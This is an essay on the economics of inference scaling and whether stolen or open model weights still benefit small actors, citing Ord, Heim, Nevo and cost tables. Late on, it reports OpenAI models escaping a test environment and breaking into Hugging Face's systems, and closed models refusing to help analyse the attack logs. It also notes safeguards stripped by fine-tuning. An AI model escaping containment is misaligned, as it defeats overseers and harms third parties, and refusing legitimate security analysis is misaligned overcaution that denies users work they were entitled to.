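# Does inference scaling shift advantage from those who hold model weights to those who hold compute?

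## What it takes to run a model once you have its weights

Inference scaling means getting better results from a trained AI model by spending more computation each time someone uses it. It matters to the AI policy debate over who gains when a developer publishes a model or a thief copies one. If the model needs a lot of computation on every task to give its best results, a copy may be worth little to a small group and much more to a company or state with many chips. Having a copy matters more if the model gives good results cheaply.

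### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that record those strengths. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the process that adjusts these numbers until the model's output improves. In the most compute-intensive stage, the developer processes a vast body of text on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting weights are stored in a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

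Running a trained model is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. It writes one token at a time, and each requires another pass through the network. Computation therefore grows with the amount of text, and a user can cap it by setting a token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may read and write on one task.

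Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others send requests to the developer's or a partner's servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how this difference affects control over a model's use. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, as OpenAI did when it reversed an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, and its users can switch off external filters or retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gains the same freedom. But anyone who runs a private copy has to obtain the computing power that the developer would otherwise have supplied.

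The computing power needed to run a model matters more than it did a few years ago. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, which improves their results in mathematics, programming and science. Agents are models run inside software that lets them use tools such as a web browser or a command line, look at the result and decide on the next step, often over dozens of rounds. A user can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. All of these methods use more tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on 500 real programming problems and found that the average problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning question. Repeated runs on the same problem differed by up to 30 times. These figures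 don't show how much results improve as the token budget rises.

### Entry, task and volume

Running a model once you have its weights involves three costs. The entry cost is the price of enough fast memory to load the model, and it is the same for one question as for a million. The task cost is the price of the tokens used for one task. The volume cost is the price of running many tasks at once, and it depends on how many chips the user can get and how busy the user keeps them.

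The claim that anyone could run a stolen model and the claim that only a data centre could exploit it can both be true of the same model. The first usually concerns the cost of getting the model running at all, and the second usually concerns running it at high volume.

### A model with a trillion parameters

Large models now commonly use a mixture-of-experts structure, in which the network contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters might use about 50 billion for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic, but all the weights still have to be in memory because the next token may use any of them.

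At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take about 1,000 GB. NVIDIA's H200, a common data-centre accelerator, has 141 GB of fast memory. Amazon's *p5en.48xlarge* server has eight of them, with a total of 1,128 GB according to Vantage's catalogue. The model just fits, leaving about 128 GB for the text it is processing. Existing open-weight models are roughly this size. Mistral lists its Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters (41 billion active), as able to run at one byte per parameter on a single server of H200s.

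Rounding the weights from eight bits each to four halves the memory they need. NVIDIA has validated Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at four bits on eight H200s or on four of the newer B200s. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) ran GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, on four Blackwell chips, where its compressed weights took about 465 GB. Repairs made up 74.9% of their developer's commits (saved changes to the code) with the compressed local model, against 45.9% with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of compression, because the model and the agent software also differed and the study followed only one developer.

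For a renter, the entry cost is the hourly price of one server. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a reserved server with eight H200s at $47.76 to $54.92 an hour. The entry cost rises with the size of the model. Lambda, a cloud company, served Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 across two servers with eight B200s each. On the same AWS list, two such servers cost about $198 an hour in most regions. Desktop machines with large but slower memory could lower the entry cost.

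The task cost starts from the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. With 50 billion active parameters that makes

2 × 50 billion = 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

At 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a task of 100 million tokens needs 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is a large task. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the programming problem that used the most tokens averaged only about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest.

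At its rated speed of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, an H200 would finish in under three hours. In practice, chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so measured throughput is a better guide. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, publishes throughput figures for H200s running the Kimi K2 series at four-bit precision, with roughly 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. The table uses its October 2026 figures, which count both input and output tokens, to calculate the cost of processing 100 million tokens. The calculation uses a rental price of $6.88 per H200-hour for 28 November 2026, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

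| Tokens written per second for each user | Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second per H200 | Accelerator-hours for 100 million tokens | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | about 17 | 821 | 34 | $233 |
| 61 | about 10 | 673 | 41 | $284 |
| 77 | about 6 | 530 | 52 | $361 |

These figures are a little low for the example, because Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, according to the cloud vendor Spheron, and a model with 50 billion would run more slowly. Scaling in proportion raises the 34 hours in the first row to 53 and the $233 to about $364. Storing each weight in one byte instead of half a byte could double both, because the chips would have to fetch twice as much data. Even then, the task would cost hundreds of dollars rather than tens of thousands. The rest of this report uses 50 accelerator-hours and $344 as approximate figures.

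The rental price is the least stable number here. EconoTimes reported that the H200's price rose 14.7% in a single week, although its figure of $6.88 per chip-hour is close to the $5.97 to $6.87 on the August AWS list. A given customer may not be able to get the chips at all. An owner pays much less than a renter. SemiAnalysis puts the cost in the first row at $0.41 per million tokens, or $41 for the task, based on its estimate of the cost of owning and operating the hardware. That is about $1.22 per chip-hour, less than a fifth of the November rent.

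### Why re-read text costs less

A raw token count overstates the computation an agent's work requires, because most of the tokens are text the model has already processed. At every step, the agent software sends back the whole history, including the instructions, the earlier replies and the output of every tool. The total number of tokens therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out. Suppose each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens. The session contains 100,000 tokens of distinct text, but the model receives 1,000 on the first step, 2,000 on the second and so on, for a total of about 5 million.

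Servers avoid most of the repeated work by keeping a key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results for text they have already processed. When a new request begins with the same text, the server loads those results and computes only the rest. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) uses production logs from GitHub Copilot's coding agent. The median request had 68,000 tokens of context, of which about 63,000 came from the cache, and the model wrote 247 tokens in reply, so about 8% of the text needed fresh computation. If the 100-million-token task had the same proportions, it would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP instead of 10¹⁹, excluding the extra computation needed to relate each new token to a long context.

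When Peng and colleagues ran their study, Anthropic charged $5.00 per million tokens of new input to Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.50 per million tokens of cached input. Because 99.3% of their input came from the cache, they paid an effective $0.57 per million tokens, 88.6% less than without caching. People who run their own copy of a model can also cache input. The local GLM server in the study took 86.4% of its input from the cache.

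However, the dollar cost falls by less than the amount of arithmetic. The stored results occupy accelerator memory that could otherwise hold other users' work, and the chip has to read them for every token it writes. In the energy model of *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, reading the stored context for one more token takes 13.3 times as much energy in a typical agent request as in an ordinary chat, with or without caching between requests. Bai and colleagues found that input remained the larger part of an agent's bill even after the discount. The table above assumes no reuse between requests, so it is best read as a high estimate for an agent and a fair one for work made up of fresh text.

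### Batching and the cost of volume

Batching means serving many requests at once on the same chips. To write a token, a chip must read the weights from memory, and it can use a single read for one user's token or for a hundred users' tokens. Erdil considers the simplest case, a model without experts on one chip. Let N be the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the bytes the chip can read per second, C the operations it can perform per second, and b the number of requests in the batch. Each step takes as long as the slower of reading the weights (pN/B) and doing the arithmetic (2Nb/C), and the chip time per token is that duration divided by b. While reading is slower, doubling the batch halves the chip time per token without lengthening the step, until the two take equally long at b = pC/(2B). Beyond that point, a larger batch makes each step longer without reducing the chip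 time per token. A model with experts needs a larger batch to reach that point, because different users' tokens use different parts of the network.

On real hardware, larger batches slow each user somewhat, as the table shows. Going from 6 simultaneous requests to 17 raised each chip's output by 55% but cut each user's speed from 77 tokens a second to 45. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, H200s that served each user at 26 tokens a second produced about 1,055 tokens a second per chip.

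A small actor with one task and one rented server gets little of this benefit. If the task is a single chain of steps, the server handles one request at a time, but the actor still pays for all eight chips. With the same mix of reading and writing, 100 million tokens include about 11 million written ones. At 92 tokens a second, the top of the range in SemiAnalysis's comparison, writing them takes about 34 hours and costs roughly $1,850, eight times the figure in the first row. If the task allows it, the actor can avoid much of that extra cost by splitting the work into parallel attempts. Caching would also help.

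The same effect can make a commercial service cheaper than a private copy. Peng and colleagues calculated that the local model cost $2.83 per million tokens even when the developer shared the hardware with others, against $0.57 for the commercial service's closed model, mainly because the local chips were less busy. But over the whole project, including labour, using the shared hardware cost 40.1% less than the commercial service, while using hardware reserved for the one developer cost 43.8% more.

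With full batches, running a thousand tasks of 100 million tokens each takes 50,000 accelerator-hours and costs about $344,000, which is near the limit of what a small actor can spend. A single server would take about 260 days to finish them. Running a million such tasks within a month would occupy about 69,000 accelerators, which would cost $344 million to rent. Only a hyperscaler, a leading AI developer or a state could consider a job that size.

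### The question in exact terms

Suppose an actor has M dollars, pays an entry cost E, and wants to do n tasks with a budget of T tokens each at a price of c per token. The actor can afford any combination for which

E + n × T × c ≤ M.

At $3.44 per million tokens, the price in the round figures above, $100,000 buys about 29 billion tokens if the entry cost is small. That is enough for 290 tasks at 100 million tokens each, 29 tasks at a billion each, or one attempt that uses all 29 billion. A compute holder has a larger budget, M, and also a lower cost per token, c, because it owns its hardware and runs full batches.

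An actor who has the weights can choose n and T without anyone's permission, within the limit set by the inequality. How much that limit matters depends on the task. Someone who needs a single success at a task that the model solves within 10 million tokens is at no disadvantage to a rival with a thousand times the budget. The disadvantage may be large if the success rate keeps rising at budgets only the rival can afford, if the work has to be repeated for a hundred thousand targets, or if the rival is a defender whose extra spending cancels the attacker's. We therefore have to specify the actor, task and scale before asking how much more a compute holder can achieve than a small actor with the same weights, at the T and n that each can afford.

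## The case that advantage moves to whoever has the most compute

Some researchers think that an actor with a lot of compute can achieve far more than a small actor with the same weights. They argue that AI produces its best results only when the user spends heavily on compute for every new task. Having a copy of the weights doesn't reduce this expense, and small actors can't afford it. On this view, publishing or stealing weights does less to equalise power, and the most useful AI is concentrated among hyperscalers, leading AI companies and states that have many chips.

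Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, set out most of this argument in February 2025. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, had already begun applying it to competition between the United States and China.

### A cost that returns with every task

The argument began with results OpenAI published in late 2024. Its reasoning model o1 scored higher on AIME, an American mathematics competition, when it used more computation per problem, and every tenfold increase added about the same number of points. OpenAI's o3 kept improving on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with up to 10,000 times as much computation as the small model o1-mini used. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, Ryan Kidd noted in a January 2025 forum post, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. Ord thought a person hired online would solve one for less than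 $5.

Ord later gave a reason to expect this to continue. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), Ord argued that this training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of thought well. Anyone who wants the improvement has to pay for the extra tokens. The research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord had little data on reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

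Ord expects extra inference to help most when a computer can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming, and with work that takes people a long time or requires methodical reasoning. A user might apply 1,000 times the normal amount of compute to a deep mathematical problem and no extra to a question that calls for intuition. The case that advantage moves to compute holders is therefore strongest for difficult technical work and long projects.

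In a May 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compared a model to an employee. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is like sending the employee through school and university. Inference is like the time the employee then spends on a job. Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of pre-training but still has to pay for inference.

The prices in the previous section show when those hours become unaffordable. At $344 for a task of 100 million tokens, a small actor with $100,000 could pay for 290 tasks, and a company with $100 million could pay for 290,000. If the best results come to require 100 times as many tokens, each task will cost $34,400, so the small actor could pay for two and the company for about 2,900. The company could still do roughly 1,000 times as many tasks, but the small actor would have almost no room for a failed attempt.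 After another tenfold increase, the small actor could not pay for even one task, while the company could still pay for 290.

### Ord's 100-fold scenario

Ord published *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* on 13 February 2025, after press reports that models with much more pre-training than GPT-4 had disappointed their developers. He thought the developers might be running out of high-quality text. He distinguishes between developers using extra inference during training to produce better models and customers paying for it each time they use a model. His conclusions about weights apply to the second case. He imagines that pre-training stalls at about the level of GPT-4 while the inference used on each task grows by a factor of 100.

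To compare the two kinds of spending, he offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of 10:

effective increase = increase in pre-training + 0.7 × increase in inference.

Under the rule, a 100-fold increase in inference (two orders of magnitude) would improve performance about as much as a 25-fold increase in pre-training (1.4 orders of magnitude). Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas, because the benefit depends on the task.

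Inference scaling would reduce the number of copies of a model that can run at once. When a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that those chips could run millions of copies. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, a developer that expected the equivalent of a million AI workers would get 10,000, or a million working at a hundredth of the speed. The real loss would be smaller, since a model given more pre-training instead would usually have more weights and also cost more to run, as Ord acknowledged to 80,000 Hours. Even so, the first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers. Whoever had the most chips could run the most copies.

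Inference scaling would reduce the share of costs that a thief saves by stealing a model's weights, because the thief avoids paying for training but still has to pay for inference. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion a year on inference. A thief offering the same service for a year would save half the total. If inference spending grew 100-fold, the thief would save $1 billion out of $101 billion, or about 1%. The saving itself would also shrink over time, because better algorithms and hardware make it cheaper to train a model of the same quality. Ord puts the decline at about a factor of four per year, which would reduce the $1 billion to around $60 million after two years.

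All of this assumes that the thief wants to use the model on a large scale. Ord makes this assumption explicit when he says that inference would account for most of the cost if the thief used the model at anything like the scale of the current leading services.

When most of the cost of a model lies in training, a company that publishes the weights gives users the benefit of the computation it spent on training. In Ord's scenario, people who download the weights also have to supply much more of their own compute, first 10 times as much and then 100 times as much. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become less valuable to their users and less dangerous as a way to spread harmful capabilities.

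Inequality would also grow among the customers of closed models. For a time, anyone with $20 a month could use the best system OpenAI offered to the public. Ord compared this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a homeless person drink the same Coca-Cola. OpenAI then introduced a subscription at 10 times the price for the version that used the most inference. Ord worries more about what developers might do privately. In the interview, he imagined a company or its home government using a million times the usual inference on a few important questions of its own. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the total would be no more than a million ordinary users consume. The company would have an advantage even over rich customers, since it decides what to offer them.

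### Why Ord later wrote "somewhat"

In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI published a revised version as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. In the February abstract, Ord wrote that rapid growth in inference at deployment would lower the importance of open-weight models and of securing closed ones. He changed this to "somewhat lower" in the October abstract and repeated the qualification in the headings and conclusion.

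Ord's economic reasoning hardly changed. Someone who steals the weights still has to pay for inference, and Ord now says that theft becomes "much less appealing". He left out the estimate that the value of avoiding training falls fourfold each year, and he now says pre-training stalls at GPT-5 rather than GPT-4.

The important addition is an exception for someone who needs only a few tasks done, such as finding information for a chemical or biological weapon. Inference scaling could benefit them, because more models could then perform well enough. Ord applies this to both stolen and open weights. The exception weakens the conclusion more than anything else in the new text, though Ord doesn't say it is why he added "somewhat".

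He had considered parts of this idea before. In February he warned that somebody might use 100,000 times the normal inference on a small number of important tasks and get the performance of a much better model. But he treated this as a problem for laws that single out models by their training compute, such as the EU's AI Act, and did not apply it to the value of weights. In the May interview he wondered whether an actor with a lot of compute could "soup up" openly available weights, which would make proliferation worse. He was unsure that this mattered, since an actor with that much compute could train its own model. The October exception covers a case that this reply leaves out, in which a small group can pay for a few expensive tasks but couldn't train a leading model.

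### Terrorists and states

Kidd had reached a similar conclusion about theft a month before Ord's first paper. He expected developers to build smaller models that needed more inference to do equally good work. Smaller files are easier to steal because they can more easily slip past limits on how much data may leave a data centre. But Kidd thought terrorists would struggle to get enough money or hardware to produce much output from a stolen model. If one state stole from another, the state with more chips and power could still outcompete the other. He was therefore less worried about the "unilateralist's curse", the danger that when many actors can each do something harmful alone, the least cautious will go ahead.

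Kidd's prices support only part of this. At $3,000 a task, a group with $100,000 could run o3 at full strength 33 times. That would rule out a large campaign but not a single attack that depended on a few good answers. Kidd also wrote that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. If that continued, a $3,000 task would cost $3 after three years. He said he had written the post quickly and was far from an expert on its subjects. A commenter, Gwern, replied that developers would use the expensive answers to train later models, which would need less inference. In that case, a thief who waited to steal a later model would get some of the benefit of that spending in its weights.

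The argument applies more naturally to states, which usually want to use AI for many things. In ChinaTalk's December 2024 podcast *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim said that if a model takes 10 seconds to answer when it used to take one, it occupies the chips for 10 times as long and nobody else can use them. This ignores batching, but longer answers do use more of the available capacity. A country short of chips might be able to serve only 1 million users instead of 10 million. Its companies would then collect less data and revenue, leaving them less money for chips to train the next model. Heim also expected AI to take over some AI research, so a developer with 10 times the compute would in effect have 10 times as many AI employees.

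Heim and Miller were discussing American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Critics had cited the strong models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that the controls had failed. Heim answered that a country can find enough chips to train one good model and still lack the chips to offer it widely. He thought restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, probably affect running models more than training them. Miller wondered whether this changed the purpose of the controls. The United States might hope to stop China from training a model for a particular military use, but limiting the infrastructure that runs models for millions of uses has more to do with the productivity of the whole economy.

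Heim went further in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought this mattered less than people believed. He compared chips to production lines, since a manufacturer with only a few lines can still make one excellent product but can't make many products, or make them as cheaply as a larger competitor. He estimated that the United States had roughly 10 times as much compute as China and could therefore use 10 times as many AI workers. However, a chart in the same article puts the American share of compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, which implies a ratio closer to six.

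Extra chips are an advantage only if there is useful work for them. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Miller mentioned reports that renting AI chips cost less in China than in the United States. He said that either China had enough chips or demand was lower than expected. In both cases, the shortage Heim described wasn't yet holding Chinese users back. Heim noted that many applications need little compute, and he expected shortages to matter most for highly advanced agents.

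Later forecasts and market data don't settle the matter. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China steals finished American weights but never closes the gap because it has less compute. The scenario reflects the group's own expectations, so it isn't independent evidence. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by contrast, estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its controls. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. These figures count against the expectation that a chip shortage would keep Chinese models far behind. But Heim had predicted that the models would converge, and the popularity of a model that anyone can host doesn't show whose chips run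 it.

### How inference scaling could spread power

Ord also expects some effects of inference scaling to work against concentration. Training a large model works best with all the chips in one place, which creates an enormous demand for electricity there. Inference chips don't need to be together, especially when the user runs many separate attempts and picks the best. A medium-sized company or state could therefore combine several modest data centres instead of building one huge site. But a hyperscaler can also spread the work across its own data centres, so more sites doesn't necessarily mean more owners.

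Inference scaling might make it easier for smaller AI companies to compete. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, so the company with the best product can often take most of the market. Ord thinks AI could become more like making hammers, where each one costs money to produce and several manufacturers can survive. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, suggested that more of the profit would then go to the makers of scarce chips, and Ord agreed. If they are right, companies that make or own chips benefit more clearly than the leading AI companies, which gain an advantage over customers who can't afford much computation but face more competition from other developers.

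Governments might find the supply of inference harder to control. In May 2025, Ord still saw some hope in "know your customer" rules, which require cloud companies to check who is renting their chips. By October, Ord expected these rules, export controls and data centre monitoring to become less effective, because more companies would be able to supply the necessary compute. Schneider, by contrast, had said on ChinaTalk that inference scaling made the case for export controls even stronger.

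Export controls can reduce the number of chips in a country and therefore the number of AI agents it can run, but it is much harder to stop one determined customer from finding a few servers somewhere in the world. If many companies sell inference, a small actor may lack the money for a large project but doesn't need a hyperscaler's permission to run a small one.

A more basic problem is that Ord's scenario requires training to stall. Between February and October, he had to raise the level at which it stalls from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If new models keep improving, stealing each one's weights gives a thief something that extra inference on an old model may not.

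*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares many models' scores with their training compute and the number of tokens they used on each test. At any given number of tokens, models trained with more compute scored higher. To reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two figures differ by a factor of only 14. The comparison also mixes models released at different times, so better training methods may account for some of the gap.

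He also found that extra tokens eventually stopped helping in every period he studied, although newer models could usually benefit from more of them. If that holds, an actor with many chips and an inferior model can't always catch up by using more compute, so the best weights remain worth stealing. There would also be a limit to how much better a compute holder could do on any one task than a small actor with the same weights.

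## The case that weights still level the field

Other researchers, and many companies that build on open-weight models, think that having a copy of the weights still greatly narrows the gap between small and large actors. They argue that inference costs little compared with training, that anyone can buy a small amount, and that the price keeps falling. People who run their own copy also escape the developer's rules, which no customer of a closed model can do.

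### The cost a copy avoids

Sella Nevo directs the Meselson Center at RAND, where his team interviewed about 30 cybersecurity experts on who might steal AI models and how. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he said thieves would want the weights because they combine everything expensive about building a model, including the computation, data and algorithmic improvements. He cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights avoids these costs and then usually pays less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens for inference, which Nevo called "negligible". A thief might also need to work out the model's exact architecture and would need some machine learning skill, but Nevo considered these minor obstacles.

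OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, the following month, so Nevo was describing models that mostly answered straight away. His price per token is still close. Half a cent per 1,000 tokens is $5 per million, a little more than the $3.44 it cost to run a trillion-parameter model on rented chips in November 2026. But the number of tokens used has grown. At Nevo's price, an answer of 1,000 tokens costs half a cent, while a task of 100 million tokens costs $500.

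Even $500 is tiny compared with the cost of training. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. One billion dollars would pay for 2.9 million tasks at $344 each. If every task needed 100 times as many tokens, the same amount would still pay for 29,000 tasks.

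But a small actor with $100,000 could afford only two of them. Nevo's comparison with training therefore still holds for reasoning models, but it no longer follows that anyone with the weights can afford to get the best results from them. In March 2025, when reasoning models were already available, 80,000 Hours included a segment from Nevo on the value of weights in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*. The compilation reused older interviews, though, so we can't tell from it whether he had changed his mind.

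The same comparison explains why Ord reached such a different conclusion about theft. Let K be the cost of training, n the number of tasks the thief wants to do and p the price of each. Theft saves

K / (K + n × p)

of the total cost. Ord's thief saves only about 1%, because a commercial service needs so much inference. A group that steals the same $1 billion model and spends $100,000 on inference saves 99.99%, and it could never have paid for the training.

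Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value when the developer releases a better model. Nevo thought this mattered for competition between countries, although theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He was more concerned about someone using a model to do "something terrible". A model that is good enough for that remains good enough after its developer releases a better one. It also remains good enough when a rival spends far more on inference, unless the rival uses the results to defend the intended target.

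### Buying a small amount

An actor with $100,000 has one ten-thousandth of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. If it spends the money on training, it gets a much weaker model. If it already has the frontier model's weights and spends the money on inference, it can run 290 tasks of 100 million tokens each, and each task should go about as well as it would for a hyperscaler using the same weights and token budget.

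Users of open-weight models don't have to rent a whole server. Any company with servers can host such a model and sell access to it, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out, and competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of the computation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared prices in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At the developers' advertised prices, a simulated cyberattack that used its full limit of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used other companies to run the open models, so its actual costs may have differed. These prices are well below $344, probably in part because an agent re-reads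 so much of its own text.

A thief can't use this market, because no reputable company would knowingly host a stolen model. The thief has to find whole servers and keep them busy. Eight H200s cost around $50 an hour, which is still little compared with the cost of a training run.

Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. This also helps weight holders, because weights don't expire and their owner can do more with the same money whenever computation gets cheaper. If the price of a difficult task falls from $34,400 to $3,440, a company with $100 million can do about 29,000 tasks instead of 2,900, and a small actor with $100,000 can do 29 instead of two. Both gain by the same factor, but the small actor can now afford several failed attempts.

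### Why release is irreversible

Because nobody can recall published weights or monitor every private copy, AISI concludes that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. Users have already fine-tuned open-weight text models (trained them a little more on new examples) to produce thousands of versions with the safeguards disabled. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

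Developers can still influence what they release and how fast it spreads. In a 2025 post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, AISI notes that ending downloads can slow the spread of a harmful model, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Training a model to resist tampering doesn't work well yet, because a few dozen examples can undo it within minutes. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better. In joint research with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, AISI found this could be more than 10 times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added later. Developers can therefore keep some dangerous skills out of a published model, but they can't fix mistakes in copies people have already downloaded.

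Falling prices make this more serious. Suppose a developer publishes a model after concluding that one harmful task would cost $1 million in inference, more than any likely attacker could pay. If the price later falls to $10,000, the developer can't take the model back. The high price would only have delayed the misuse, which would help only if defenders used the time.

The irreversibility of releasing weights also protects legitimate users. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Joe Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).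 Ordinary customers couldn't buy access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, until it returned on 1 July (Schenck, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, 2026).

Lawfare reported that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as access without borders. Customers who switched to it would have had a model nobody could turn off, but it was several months behind the best closed models on AISI's cyber tests.

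In another case, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack logs. Commercial closed models refused because the material looked like a security risk, so the company ran open models itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). More compute wouldn't have stopped the closed models from refusing.

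Weight holders who rent chips avoid oversight by the model's developer, but they still depend on the company that owns the chips and can be overseen by it. Only people with their own hardware avoid both.

### What advocates say about access and competition

Later in July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a public letter to American policymakers. They argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. An organisation can use a cheap specialised model for most of its work and an expensive one for the few problems that need it. If most organisations use AI this way, the high cost of the hardest tasks affects only a small part of their work.

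The signatories also expect open weights to increase competition among model developers, cloud companies, chip makers and application developers. Customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that closed models can fail too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

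AISI's 2025 post says that open-weight systems reduce market concentration. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from November 2026, adds that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. Few of the main participants want a complete ban on open weights. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that nobody can revoke or update published weights. But Anthropic also opposes a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

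The signatories have commercial reasons for their position. Axios observes that companies selling chips and other infrastructure benefit from every additional model, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from models that only they can offer. OpenAI signed anyway, as did the hyperscalers Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The hyperscalers' support is consistent with the view that advantage is moving to compute holders. If people who download a model have to buy inference, chip owners gain customers. Open weights could then reduce the power of model developers and increase the income of cloud companies.

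Weights can equalise access only if someone keeps publishing good ones. The Manhattan Institute complains that American companies release open models as one-offs, so other businesses can't plan around them. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that people who get the weights without the training data or code inherit the original developer's decisions, and that downloads are concentrated on relatively few models.

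The Chinese government may also restrict the supply. Draft export controls published in October 2026 would cover models that meet technical thresholds, including 10²⁶ FLOP of computation, two trillion parameters or a top-10 place on relevant leaderboards, as Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Consultation ran until 15 November. Such rules could leave foreign businesses with ageing models, but they would not stop an attacker who already has a good enough copy.

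### Users who don't need scale

The main objection to this argument is that a company can have the right to run a model without the means to run it at scale. The companies partly concede this in their letter when they ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to compute. A startup that downloads a free model and attracts a million customers has to pay for their inference, and may have to buy it from a hyperscaler that sells a competing product. The weights let the startup enter the market, but its costs will be higher than those of a rival that owns chips.

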